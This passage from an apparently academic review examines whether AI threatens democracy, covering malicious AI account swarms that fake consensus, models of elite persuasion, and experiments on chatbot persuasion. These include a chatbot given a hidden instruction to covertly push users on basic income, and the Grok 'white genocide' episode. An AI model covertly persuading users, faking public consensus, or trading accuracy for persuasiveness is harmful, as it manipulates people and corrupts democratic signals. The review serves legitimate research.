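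The main evidence for Hall and Deardorff's subsidy theory is that lobbyists favour their allies. Foster (2021), in *Testing theories of lobbying*, points out that it is hard to tell who counts as an ally and that this pattern can't show which theory is right. A legislator who seems friendly may already have been paid. Gilens and Page's interest-group coefficient is ambiguous in the same way, since policy could follow organised groups because they buy votes, change minds or supply labour. A better test is whether legislators work harder on an issue after a lobbyist helps them. The subsidy theory would be wrong if that help had as much effect on undecided legislators as on allies.

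### False consensus

An official with plenty of time and staff can still be wrong about who the public is. *Common-Knowledge Attacks on Democracy* (Farrell and Schneier, 2018) treats a country as an information system that can be attacked like a computer network. It separates common political knowledge, which nearly everyone accepts, from contested political knowledge, which people argue about. Citizens of a stable democracy disagree about who should govern, but they know how elections work, who the parties and groups are, and roughly how much support each has. Stable autocracies need people to know who rules but not how many others object.

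*Information Attacks on Democracies* uses Tunisia before the Arab Spring as an example. The government made people support it in public, so its opponents could not tell how many they were. Facebook let them find out, and when an incident set off a protest, they quickly organised mass demonstrations. If the internet is flooded with voices that may or may not be real, opponents can't find each other, which protects an autocrat. The same flood harms a democracy, because groups no longer know whom they are dealing with.

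An attack on common knowledge can succeed without changing anyone's opinion. A coalition like ISAIAH in Minnesota holds together because its leaders know who the members are and what they will accept. If a party leader can't tell whether a tenants' association has 5,000 members or one operator with 5,000 accounts, the leader has no sound basis for bargaining with it. Farrell and Schneier add that attacks by insiders deserve as much concern as attacks by foreigners. A politician who falsely claims that an election was rigged also destroys common knowledge.

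AI could make fake public support much more convincing. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn of influence campaigns on a new scale. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across platforms. Older networks of fake accounts were easier to detect because they posted similar things at similar times. Accounts that each have their own habits and slang are harder to link. If placed in communities that normally disagree, they could make a position look as if it had support from every side.

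Such a consensus misleads because people treat posts from seemingly different people as independent evidence. Suppose an aide thinks it equally likely that most residents oppose the fee and that most support it. She judges that a post against the fee is twice as likely to appear if most residents oppose it. After ten independent posts against the fee, her odds that most residents oppose it should be 1,024 to 1 (2¹⁰ to 1). If one operator wrote all ten and would have written them whatever residents thought, her odds should still be 1 to 1, and her only error is assuming that ten people wrote the posts.

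Schroeder and colleagues also describe swarms that harass politicians and journalists with what looks like spontaneous public anger until their targets withdraw from public life. They present all these harms as conditional, and their own historical example is a reason for caution. In Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to the limits of human operators, which AI removes. It may equally be that accounts without a real following reach few people outside a small, already partisan audience, which adding more accounts would not change. In October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which discusses Mali and Ethiopia, still called swarm capabilities "emerging rather than entrenched".

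The theory holds only if intermediaries treat online talk as a sign of public opinion and have no quick way to check it. An aide who ignores social media is safe from a swarm there, and a well-run poll or an election can restore common knowledge of who supports what, unless people distrust those too. Exposing a swarm can also do harm, and Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some attackers may welcome it because news of fake accounts makes people doubt the real ones.

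### Leaders who choose how divided the public should be

In all these accounts, somebody outside the intermediary is trying to influence it. *Polarization by Design*, by the economist Nadav Kunievsky (2025), models a governing elite that can enact a policy only if at least half the public supports it. The elite can pay to shift public support, and the cost rises more steeply the further opinion has to move. The policy it prefers may also change from year to year with circumstances.

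Suppose, with invented values, that getting the policy it wants is worth 1 to the elite and that moving a share *x* of the public costs 25*x*². Raising support from 40 to 50 percent costs 25 × 0.1², or 0.25, so the elite does it. Raising support from 30 to 50 percent costs 1, the full value of the policy, so the elite doesn't try if support starts below 30 percent. If AI cut the cost to a quarter, the elite would try whenever support was above 10 percent.

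With a single elite, cheaper persuasion divides the public. Suppose 70 percent already back the policy the elite wants this year, and there is an even chance that it will want the opposite next year. If it leaves opinion alone, reversing the majority would cost 1, as much as the new policy is worth, so its expected gain next year is 0.5. If it pays 0.25 now to lower support to 60 percent, it keeps its majority and a later reversal would cost only 0.25. That raises its expected gain next year to 0.875, or 0.625 after subtracting this year's payment. A nearly even split thus insures the elite against a change in what it wants. Kunievsky proves that a lone elite never moves opinion away from 50 percent, and that it moves opinion towards 50 percent faster as persuasion gets cheaper.

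When two elites with opposite aims take turns in power, one that leaves support for its policy at 60 percent lets its rival reverse the majority for a quarter of what the rival would gain. At 70 percent, the reversal would cost as much as the rival would gain. The elite in power may therefore build a larger majority to protect its policy, which Kunievsky calls a semi-lock, and this moves the public towards agreement. But the majority needed for protection grows as persuasion gets cheaper. At a quarter of the original cost it is 90 percent, and at a tenth even a unanimous public could be turned, so neither elite can protect its policy this way. In Kunievsky's simulations, broad agreement can last when costs are high, but opinion drifts to an even split when they are low.

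Polarization here means how evenly the public is divided, not how much the two sides dislike each other. The model also favors elites, because it has no newspapers or critics, only the side in power tries to persuade, and voters change their views if someone spends enough on persuasion. Kunievsky leaves open whether the elite is selfish or public-spirited, and he does not count the harm that division does to society.

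The easiest assumption to test is that AI makes persuasion much cheaper. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that ordinary campaigning costs about $100 per vote gained and a chatbot between $48 and $74, if conversations work as well in real life as in experiments. That is a saving of between a quarter and a half, far less than the fall in costs that would greatly change the outcome in Kunievsky's model. In the $74 estimate, each conversation costs $3.68, including about 5 cents to run the AI. Most of the rest is advertising to find people willing to talk to a chatbot, and better models won't make that much cheaper. A party leader doesn't need this advertising to reach supporters, because they already listen to him.

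### How the routes feed each other

Kunievsky's model is the strongest objection to asking whether AI threatens democracy through voters or through intermediaries. In the model, intermediaries persuade voters, so the threat can't be assigned to only one of them. For example, a party that uses AI to persuade its own supporters is engaged in mass persuasion, but it is also an intermediary that has started producing its supporters' opinions instead of passing them upwards.

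The other mechanisms are also linked. Hall and Miler argue that lobbyists subsidise legislators with free labour, and that those legislators then press agencies on the lobbyists' behalf. Schroeder and colleagues expect that people who can no longer tell real accounts from fake ones will turn to celebrities, politicians and established outlets. A swarm of fake accounts could therefore make voters rely more on elite cues even if it persuaded nobody, which would make it more rewarding to influence those elites.

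A false signal can even become true. Suppose a swarm convinces a party leader that his supporters hate the heater fee when most have no view on it. He denounces the fee, and his supporters adopt his position, as voters did in Lenz's panel studies, so most of them now oppose it.

This limits what premise 2 can prove. Experiments may show that chatbots and anonymous accounts persuade few voters, but that would show only that voters are hard for strangers to persuade, not that they are hard to persuade in general.

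## Survey experiments on how far AI conversations move voters

A series of experiments in which chatbots changed many people's views poses a challenge to premise 2, that AI in practice changes the views or votes of few citizens. Researchers paid people to discuss politics with an AI system in an online survey and asked their opinions before and after. The chatbots usually moved people several points on a 100-point scale, more than campaign videos or human persuaders communicating by text did. There is less agreement about how much these shifts matter outside a survey.

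### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies, with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues, and the researchers told the model which side to argue. The average effect, measured as the difference in final ratings from a control group that had no persuasive conversation, was 9.4 points.

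People who read a 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved 6.1 points, and people who talked to the same model moved about 3 points more. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), an earlier American study, found no clear advantage for interactive or tailored messages over a generic one. The much larger British study did find an advantage for interaction, but its results on tailoring were largely similar.

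To find out what made the models persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues varied the models, their instructions and their post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behavior after it has learned to predict text. The table shows each gain next to the effect it increased.

| Change | Effect before (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power to train the model | 10.6 | 1.6 |
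| A later version of GPT-4o, with different post-training | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several draft replies, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| The same method, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Tailoring the argument to the person | 8.5 | 0.4 |

Tailoring messages had the smallest effect, although much of the worry about AI persuasion concerns messages built from personal data. Giving the model a participant's own account of their view added less than a point, as did training it on data about age, ideology and party.

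The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a participant's mind most. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 drafts and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, which matched the 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without going through a large company or its safeguards.

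The chatbot made more checkable claims under all the successful changes. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Telling the model to reframe the issue in the participant's moral terms, or to use deep canvassing (a method built on sympathetic listening), worked less well than just telling it to be persuasive.

The extra claims were less accurate. Fact-checking rated 81 percent of all claims as accurate, but the later GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78 percent under other instructions to 62 percent when the researchers told it to concentrate on facts. They estimated that a chatbot combining every advantage would move people by 15.9 points, and those who started out opposed by 26.5 points, while getting about 30 percent of its claims wrong. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Falsehood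 therefore doesn't seem to be what persuades people, and the inaccuracy looks like a by-product of pressing a model for more evidence.

A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

### Candidates in three elections

Voters may have firmer views of candidates than of policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested this before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned 2,306 Americans, 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles to a chatbot that argued for one of two leading candidates. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

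In the best-known result, the chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her. Bailey and Torres say this was roughly four times the average effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The chatbot supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points toward him, according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*.

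The 3.9 points are the average movement among Trump voters on a scale from 0, a firm preference for Harris, to 100, a firm preference for Trump. They don't show what percentage of those voters changed sides. If 100 Trump voters all moved from 90 to 86, the average would fall by 4 points and nobody's vote would change. If four of them moved from 100 to 0 and the rest stayed where they were, the average would also fall by 4 points, but Trump would lose four votes.

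Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day. The share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 points after a conversation with her chatbot, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points after a conversation with his. These gains were about as large among a candidate's existing supporters as among opponents, so some of the increase probably came from firming up existing support. Each chatbot also raised its own side's stated likelihood of voting by a little over 2 points on a 100-point scale, and had no clear effect on the other side's. David Rand, a senior member of the team, told Scientific American that the American shift was "not a huge effect".

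The effects were larger in Canada and Poland than in the United States. People who talked to chatbots for opposing candidates ended about 10 points apart in candidate preference and 6 to 10 points apart in stated vote. In The Star's *Studies* (2025), Rand said that roughly one respondent in 10 switched. But the gap roughly adds together the effects of both chatbots, so it overstates what one campaign would gain. In Canada, the chatbot for the Liberal leader, Mark Carney, raised his stated vote by 5 points, and the one for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, raised his by 7. Americans probably moved less because they had already made up their minds. A model based mainly on people's starting preferences accounted for 94 percent of the variation in final preferences in the United States, against about 80 percent in the other two countries.

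Here too, the chatbots were less persuasive when the researchers forbade them to use facts and evidence. The gap in preferences shrank from 10 points to about 4 in Canada and about 2 in Poland. Without facts, the chatbot for Karol Nawrocki, the right-wing candidate in Poland, moved his own supporters 3.3 points toward his opponent. Chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

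The team found its biggest shifts on a Massachusetts ballot question on legalising psychedelic substances. Among 193 people without strong views, those whose chatbot argued for yes ended 23 points above those whose chatbot argued for no. The sample is small, but the result supports the rival view on referendums, where voters have no familiar candidate to go by.

About a third of the effect on Americans' candidate preferences remained a month later (Vargiu and Nai 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*).

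### Campaign videos, debaters and canvassers

Chatbots threaten elections more if they persuade voters better than what campaigns already use. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports an August 2025 experiment that compared four models with a 30- to 60-second video in which a person argued for letting immigrants without legal status pay in-state college tuition. Relative to a placebo group, the video raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. Chatbots arguing against a $15 minimum wage had an effect of 13.6 points. A technical fault blanked the video on that issue, so Chen and colleagues took its effect, 5.9 points, from an earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the samples.

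These figures look larger than Lin's partly because someone who moves from neutral to slightly in favour counts as a new supporter, but raises an average on a 100-point scale only a little. The comparison with the video also combines several differences, since the chatbots wrote about 600 words, answered objections and held people's attention for longer than a minute.

In November 2025 Chen and colleagues tested newer models on 6,157 people. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, at 19 points, followed by GPT-5 at 16, Google's Gemini 3 at 15 and xAI's Grok 4 at 12, with wide margins of error. Chen and colleagues also reused the instruction that had worked best in the British study, which told the model to argue using facts. Its effect varied by model, making Claude and Grok more persuasive but cutting GPT-5's effect from 20 points to 11.

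Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, made a fairer comparison. AI systems and people discussed the same ten British policy issues through the same chat window, and participants were not told which they were talking to. The experts were paid well, with prizes of up to £1,000. The control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

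| Persuader | Preparation | Opinion moved (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey workers | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | Eight hours of paid research, plus practice | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours, including practice against the AI | 9.7 |
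| AI systems | An instruction to provide information | About 13 |

None of the human persuaders reliably beat the AI's average. Among participants who began opposed to the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the groups of human persuaders.

Speed explains most of the lead. The AI wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI to the debaters' pace and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The rules may have widened the gap, because nobody could paste text and the debaters couldn't type while they waited for an answer. A real campaigner with prepared replies would lose less time. The experiment also paired strangers, so it offers little evidence about persuasion by a friend, a pastor or a party leader whom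 the listener already trusts.

Participants were poor judges of accuracy. Whether they felt lied to had almost no relationship with the share of the persuader's claims that were false, and they felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

Most of the effect had faded when the researchers re-surveyed participants in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the people re-surveyed, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's remaining effect is small, but it came from a single conversation with a median length of 14 minutes.

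### Petitions and donations

People can change a survey answer without doing anything about it. To test whether they would act, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, child poverty and electoral reform. Signing meant going to a separate website and giving a name and email address. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, a conversation with a persuasive chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, which used newer models and different strategies.

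Across 15 combinations of model and instruction, a chatbot's effect on opinions was almost uncorrelated with its effect on petition signing (correlation 0.05). Arguing from facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get a signature, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A chatbot free to combine all the strategies raised signing by 23.7 points. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signatures came mostly from people who already had.

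This makes AI look better suited to mobilising people than the opinion studies suggest, and a petition is also a message to intermediaries. A signature won this way is genuine, because a real person chose to give it. But the researchers had told the chatbots not to reveal that they were trying to persuade, so a legislator's aide counting names would see only what looked like a rise in public concern. The signers do care, but they may have cared before the chatbot persuaded them to sign.

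In the canvasser experiments, the same pattern held for donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity raised it by 7 pence. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. The stakes were low in all these tests, and nobody has shown that a chatbot can get people to make a substantial sacrifice for a cause they opposed.

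### When people know it is AI

Several governments are moving toward requiring that people be told when they are talking to a machine. Disclosure might weaken the machine's influence, but there is little evidence that it directly reduces persuasion. The participants in the three election experiments knew that an AI was trying to persuade them, and their views still shifted. Hackenburg and colleagues add that researchers have not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive.

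The label does change what people think of the sender. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch described an encounter with a campaign to 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain, randomly varying whether the campaigner was a person or a chatbot and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade. In both countries, people found the chatbot version less acceptable, less beneficial and more threatening to their freedom to form their own opinion. They also trusted the organisation behind it less and were more inclined to avoid its campaigns in future. An open intention to persuade drew similar negative reactions, whether the campaigner was a person or a chatbot.

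Disclosure could thus limit AI persuasion by shrinking its future audience, even if it doesn't make any one conversation less persuasive. A campaign that hides its use of a chatbot avoids the penalty until someone finds out.

Distrust of the chatbot may also make it less persuasive. In the Canadian experiment, people who generally trusted AI moved further than people who didn't. Lin and colleagues looked for this pattern after the fact, so it only weakly suggests that people who think a chatbot is biased would resist it.

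### What a paid conversation leaves out

Because participants in these experiments are paid to talk to a chatbot, they are almost certain to receive its message and attend to it, so the experiments measure only the acceptance half of Zaller's formula. Participants accept the arguments often enough that we can't defend premise 2 by claiming that chatbots argue badly.

How far AI conversations move voters also depends on whether voters receive the message at all, which these experiments were not designed to measure. Nobody knows how many voters would start a political conversation with a campaign's chatbot and stay in it for ten minutes. Those who would are likely to be unusually interested in politics, and may have firmer opinions than the people in the surveys. Opinion barely moved in the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, where the arguments came up only in everyday use.

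Most of these experiments also let participants hear only one side. Vargiu and Nai note that voters in a real campaign hear many competing arguments and can ignore any source they like. Much of the movement might cancel out if both parties had equally good chatbots and reached the same people, but it wouldn't if only one party had them or if the company that made them decided which positions they would argue for.

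The election experiments also did not measure how people voted. Intentions stated a few minutes after a one-sided conversation may not last until polling day, since the effects fade quickly. Repeated conversations might sustain or increase the effects, but the experiments tested only single ones.

Conversations with the Harris chatbot added 2.1 points to her stated vote. By a rough calculation, if one voter in 20 had an equally effective conversation, her share of the whole electorate would rise by about 0.1 points. If half of all voters had one, it would rise by about 1 point, enough to decide a close election.

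Researchers have to pay voters for their attention, but legislators' aides, agency staff and reporters give theirs as part of their job. A chatbot that argues well but reaches few voters could still reach most of the people who handle a particular bill. It is uncertain whether they would be as easy to persuade as survey participants, since they know more about the subject and deal with advocates every day.

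## Field experiments and election records on how much persuasion reaches voters

Field experiments and election records can test how often an argument reaches voters, the part of premise 2 that paid conversations leave out. The election records are weaker evidence because they show what campaigns and outsiders did with AI but rarely what would have happened without it.

### Eight weeks with a chatbot that took sides

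In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about baseball and sinus treatment. Velez and colleagues cite the episode as a crude example of a company steering what its chatbot tells people. They built their own chatbot to measure the effect of a subtler attempt.

The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. For about four weeks, participants used the chatbot for paid tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. It ran on two commercial models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and people who already used another AI system could carry over their preferences. The team wanted participants to know the chatbot before it tried to influence them, since people may trust a familiar assistant more than one that appears in a survey.

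In August 2026 the team randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. For 1,422 of them, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income, at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where the subject fitted. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them, with 632 users rather than 1,106, also had a single openly persuasive conversation during the final survey. Everyone earned $4 for each week with at least ten conversations.

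Velez and colleagues chose basic income as the topic to give stealth persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it comes up easily in conversations about jobs and money. On their platform, 4.5 percent of conversations were about everyday money and work and 1.8 percent were about economic problems, compared with 0.3 percent about immigration and 0.04 percent about abortion.

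Even so, after five weeks the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the stealth group. The team then added an economics story to every participant's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60 percent by the end of the experiment. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations.

The stealth chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. On the yes-or-no question about a $1,500 payment, the stealth chatbot moved opinion by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The stealth effect is barely distinguishable from zero, and seven weekly surveys during the experiment showed no detectable effect and no sign of one building up.

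More exposure did not produce a larger effect. The team predicted who would give the chatbot the most openings by replaying each person's earlier conversations under the hidden instruction. The third of participants with the most predicted openings later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. Timing may have mattered more. The effect was 0.099 SD among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 SD among those whose conversations had offered one in the week before it. This fits Zaller's idea that people most easily recall recent considerations, although people who talk about money on a given day may differ from those who don't.

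The models were persuasive enough in a separate survey test, where one conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude. The team had also run a trial on the platform in which the chatbot praised the effects of social media on mental health while participants were paid to discuss social media. It moved opinion by 0.17 SD, of which 0.10 SD remained three weeks later. Nine weeks after the trial, the effect was no longer detectable. In the main experiment, the chatbot's sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

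People in the stealth group rated their chatbot slightly more biased and slightly more intent on persuading them than users of the ordinary chatbot rated theirs, by about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale. They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they had used it just as much during the eight weeks. People noticed bias far more in the open conversation, which they rated 1.28 SD more biased than a conversation about autumn.

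Velez and colleagues list reasons why a real attempt might achieve less than their experiment. Participants were paid to keep talking, the platform nudged them towards economic topics, and opinions on a polarised issue or a well-known candidate should be harder to move. A determined company might achieve more. It could argue more forcefully, train the model to be persuasive instead of only instructing it, or feed it biased sources. The researchers had to tell participants that they might see persuasive content, but a company's users would get no such warning and might have relied on the model for years. The sample also leaned Democratic and was more politically engaged than voters in the three states.

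### Reach times acceptance

The average effect of a message on a population is the share of people who receive it multiplied by its average effect on those who do:

average effect = reach × effect on the people reached

This applies to a whole electorate Zaller's model, in which the chance of persuasion is the chance of receiving a message times the chance of accepting it. It also shows why the stealth chatbot had a much smaller effect than the open conversation. Among people who answered the final survey, the hidden instruction raised by 51 percentage points the share who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. If the instruction changed opinions only through those conversations, its effect on the people reached was about 0.07 SD (0.034 SD divided by 0.51).

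The open conversation was therefore about five times as persuasive as the stealth remarks, even among people who received the remarks. Limited reach accounts for a further factor of about two, which makes up the rest of the tenfold gap. A company whose remarks reached every user would have gained only another 0.03 SD or so, although critics of survey experiments often stress that few people will hear the arguments. To gain much more, it would have had to argue at greater length, and users notice longer arguments.

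### An example with a million voters

The table applies the effects that Velez and colleagues measured on the yes-or-no question to a million hypothetical voters who disagree with whoever controls a persuasive chatbot. Almost all the participants likewise disagreed with their chatbot. The shares in the second column are illustrative assumptions.

| Campaign | Assumed share of the million | Voters | Measured effect | Votes gained |
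|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth, everyone uses the chatbot regularly | 100% | 1,000,000 | 1 point | 10,000 |
| Stealth, three in ten use it regularly | 30% | 300,000 | 1 point | 3,000 |
| Open, one in 100 has the conversation | 1% | 10,000 | 21 points | 2,100 |
| Open, one in 20 has the conversation | 5% | 50,000 | 21 points | 10,500 |
| Open, everyone has the conversation | 100% | 1,000,000 | 21 points | 210,000 |

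The 1-point stealth effect already includes participants who never saw the argument, so multiplying it by 60 percent would adjust for reach twice. The calculation still requires an assumption about what share of voters use that chatbot as much as the participants did. The effect's confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the 10,000 votes in the first row could be anything from a loss of 16,000 to a gain of 37,000.

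An open conversation with one voter in 20 gains about as many votes as eight weeks of stealth persuasion aimed at every voter. But the 21-point effect was measured minutes after the conversation. In the American candidate experiment, roughly a third of the effect remained after a month. If the same share lasted until polling day, the gain would fall from 10,500 votes to 3,500.

Which row is realistic depends on how a campaign could get voters into such conversations. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* concludes that campaigns can currently expand traditional persuasion much more easily than persuasion by chatbot. A company with millions of regular users already has an audience, but it risks losing those users if it openly tries to persuade them.

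### Forty-nine experiments on campaigns

Political scientists found a similar gap between survey and field results long before chatbots. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in the United States with nine of their own, run with the canvassing organisation Working America. In both sets, their best estimate of the effect on which candidate people choose in a general election was zero.

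Field experiments found two rare cases in which campaigns persuaded voters. Campaigns changed some votes when a candidate took unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in finding persuadable voters. They also had an effect when they contacted voters long before election day and researchers measured the result immediately, but that effect faded. The experiments on chatbots and candidates resemble the second case, since researchers asked about voting intentions minutes after the conversation, sometimes weeks before the vote.

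The first exception is more useful to a campaign with AI. Working America ran early experiments to learn which voters its canvassers could persuade, then concentrated on similar people (Scholars Strategy Network, 2017). In one state, this won 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting by polls, experience and intuition. A chatbot could run such tests continuously and at little cost, although nobody has shown that it would find persuadable voters that canvassers miss.

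Other large experiments found little effect from advertising. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) describes one that showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months and produced only small changes in turnout. In another, researchers removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 US election and detected no change in candidate favourability, turnout or political knowledge.

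Campaigns could still influence voters even if the average effect in these experiments is zero. The experiments measure what one more contact or advertisement adds while both sides are campaigning, so they could miss what would happen if only one side had an effective tool. Kalla and Broockman's estimate is also for general elections, so it is less informative about ballot measures and party primaries, in which voters cannot go by party.

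### How often people discuss elections with a chatbot

Records of chatbot use give a rough check on the table's assumed shares. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations on Claude, the company's chatbot, from one week in September. About 5.75 percent of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51 percent concerned elections or voting, and 0.01 percent, or about 25 conversations in a sample of that size, asked whom or what to vote for.

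At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week, like the participants in the stealth experiment, would discuss an election about once every 20 weeks. Some people would discuss one much more often, and many never would. Velez and colleagues found a similar rate on their platform, where 0.74 percent of conversations were about the midterms.

People use Claude more for politics as an election approaches. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* compares eight states that held primaries in May 2026 with 22 that voted later. The primaries raised the share of conversations about politics by about 20 percent, from a base of roughly half a percent. Anthropic's figure of 5.75 percent is higher mostly because Anthropic counts a broader category of politics. Nearly half of the political conversations Free Systems counted ended in an explanation, and only 3 percent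 in advice or a recommendation.

The increase in November was much larger. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10 percent of US conversations with Claude on Election Day touched on politics and more than 5 percent were about elections or voting, ten times the September share. More people used Claude during these midterms than during any earlier US election.

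These figures describe one company's users, who may differ from users of ChatGPT or Gemini, and they count conversations instead of voters. They also don't measure how long people talked or whether the answers changed anyone's mind. But they make the table's last row look implausible for any chatbot that discusses politics only when users raise it.

### The record of 2023 and 2024

Nearly half of the world's population could vote in 2023 and 2024, in the first large round of elections after ChatGPT appeared. Simon and Altay gathered the available counts and found few cases of the AI-made falsehoods that many commentators had expected to disrupt the elections.

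| Place | What researchers or fact-checkers counted | Share made with AI |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% |
| Bangladesh | Items that professional fact-checkers examined | 1.9% |
| United States | Election misinformation tracked by the News Literacy Project | About 6% |
| Facebook, Instagram and other Meta platforms | Fact-checked misinformation during elections worldwide | Under 1% |

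Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute confirmed 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) during the British general election, and 11 in the European Union and French elections combined. Much of the AI content elsewhere was satire, translation or ordinary campaign material. In India, for example, parties used AI to reach voters in many languages.

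Simon and Altay attribute the result to limited attention and demand. The internet already holds more false material than people will ever see, and those who consume it mostly go looking for it. Making more of it, or making it look better, therefore adds few readers. Most people still get political news from a small number of sources they trust. Politicians can also spread falsehoods without technical help, and the Indian media entrepreneur Ritu Kapur remarked that "we have plenty coming from politicians".

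Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election seemed to show the opposite. Two days before the vote, a fake audio clip appeared to catch the leading pro-European candidate planning electoral fraud, and his pro-Russian rival won. Simon and Altay point out that many Slovaks already distrusted their institutions and sympathised with Russia, which could explain both the clip's popularity and the result. Nobody has established how many votes the clip changed.

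Fact-checkers can count public videos but not private conversations with chatbots, so low counts of deepfakes don't show how much persuasion of the kind tested in the survey experiments took place. Simon and Altay also argue that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, it would have left traces, such as gaps between polls and results. That argument would hold for a last-minute campaign, but voters whom a chatbot had persuaded a month earlier would have told pollsters their new preference, so polls and results would have agreed.

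They accept that better data are needed and that subtle effects remain possible, but they rule out strong, measurable ones. Linzer and Harper (2025) are more cautious and warn in *Countdown to the Midterms* that the absence of a catastrophe in 2024 should not be mistaken for stability.

### Advertising and fake accounts in US campaigns

Simon and Altay cite a manual review of the political ads in Meta's and Google's public archives. The review found no widespread use of AI to deceive voters in the 2024 US general election. People used AI more often for satire and open propaganda.

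AI can make an ad cheaper to produce, but a campaign still has to pay for people to see it. According to Simon and Altay, online campaign ads on Google and Meta cost $1.35 billion during the 2024 presidential election, and the whole election cycle cost more than $15 billion. Field experiments on advertising give little reason to expect large effects from ads made with AI. Deepfakes of an opponent may be an exception, since those experiments tested mostly conventional messages.

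Fake accounts were active in the 2026 midterms. WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026) reports that Cyabra, a company that sells detection of online manipulation, analyzed the Georgia governor's race and classified up to one in four replies on X as inauthentic in some periods, including the week of a debate. Hundreds of accounts seemed to act together, some posting within seconds of one another, and they attacked both candidates. Cyabra did not learn who ran them. The figure doesn't measure how many people read the replies, and attacks on both candidates would not obviously win votes for either. The replies could still give a reporter or campaign aide who reads them a wrong idea of how angry the public is.

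### Romania's annulled vote

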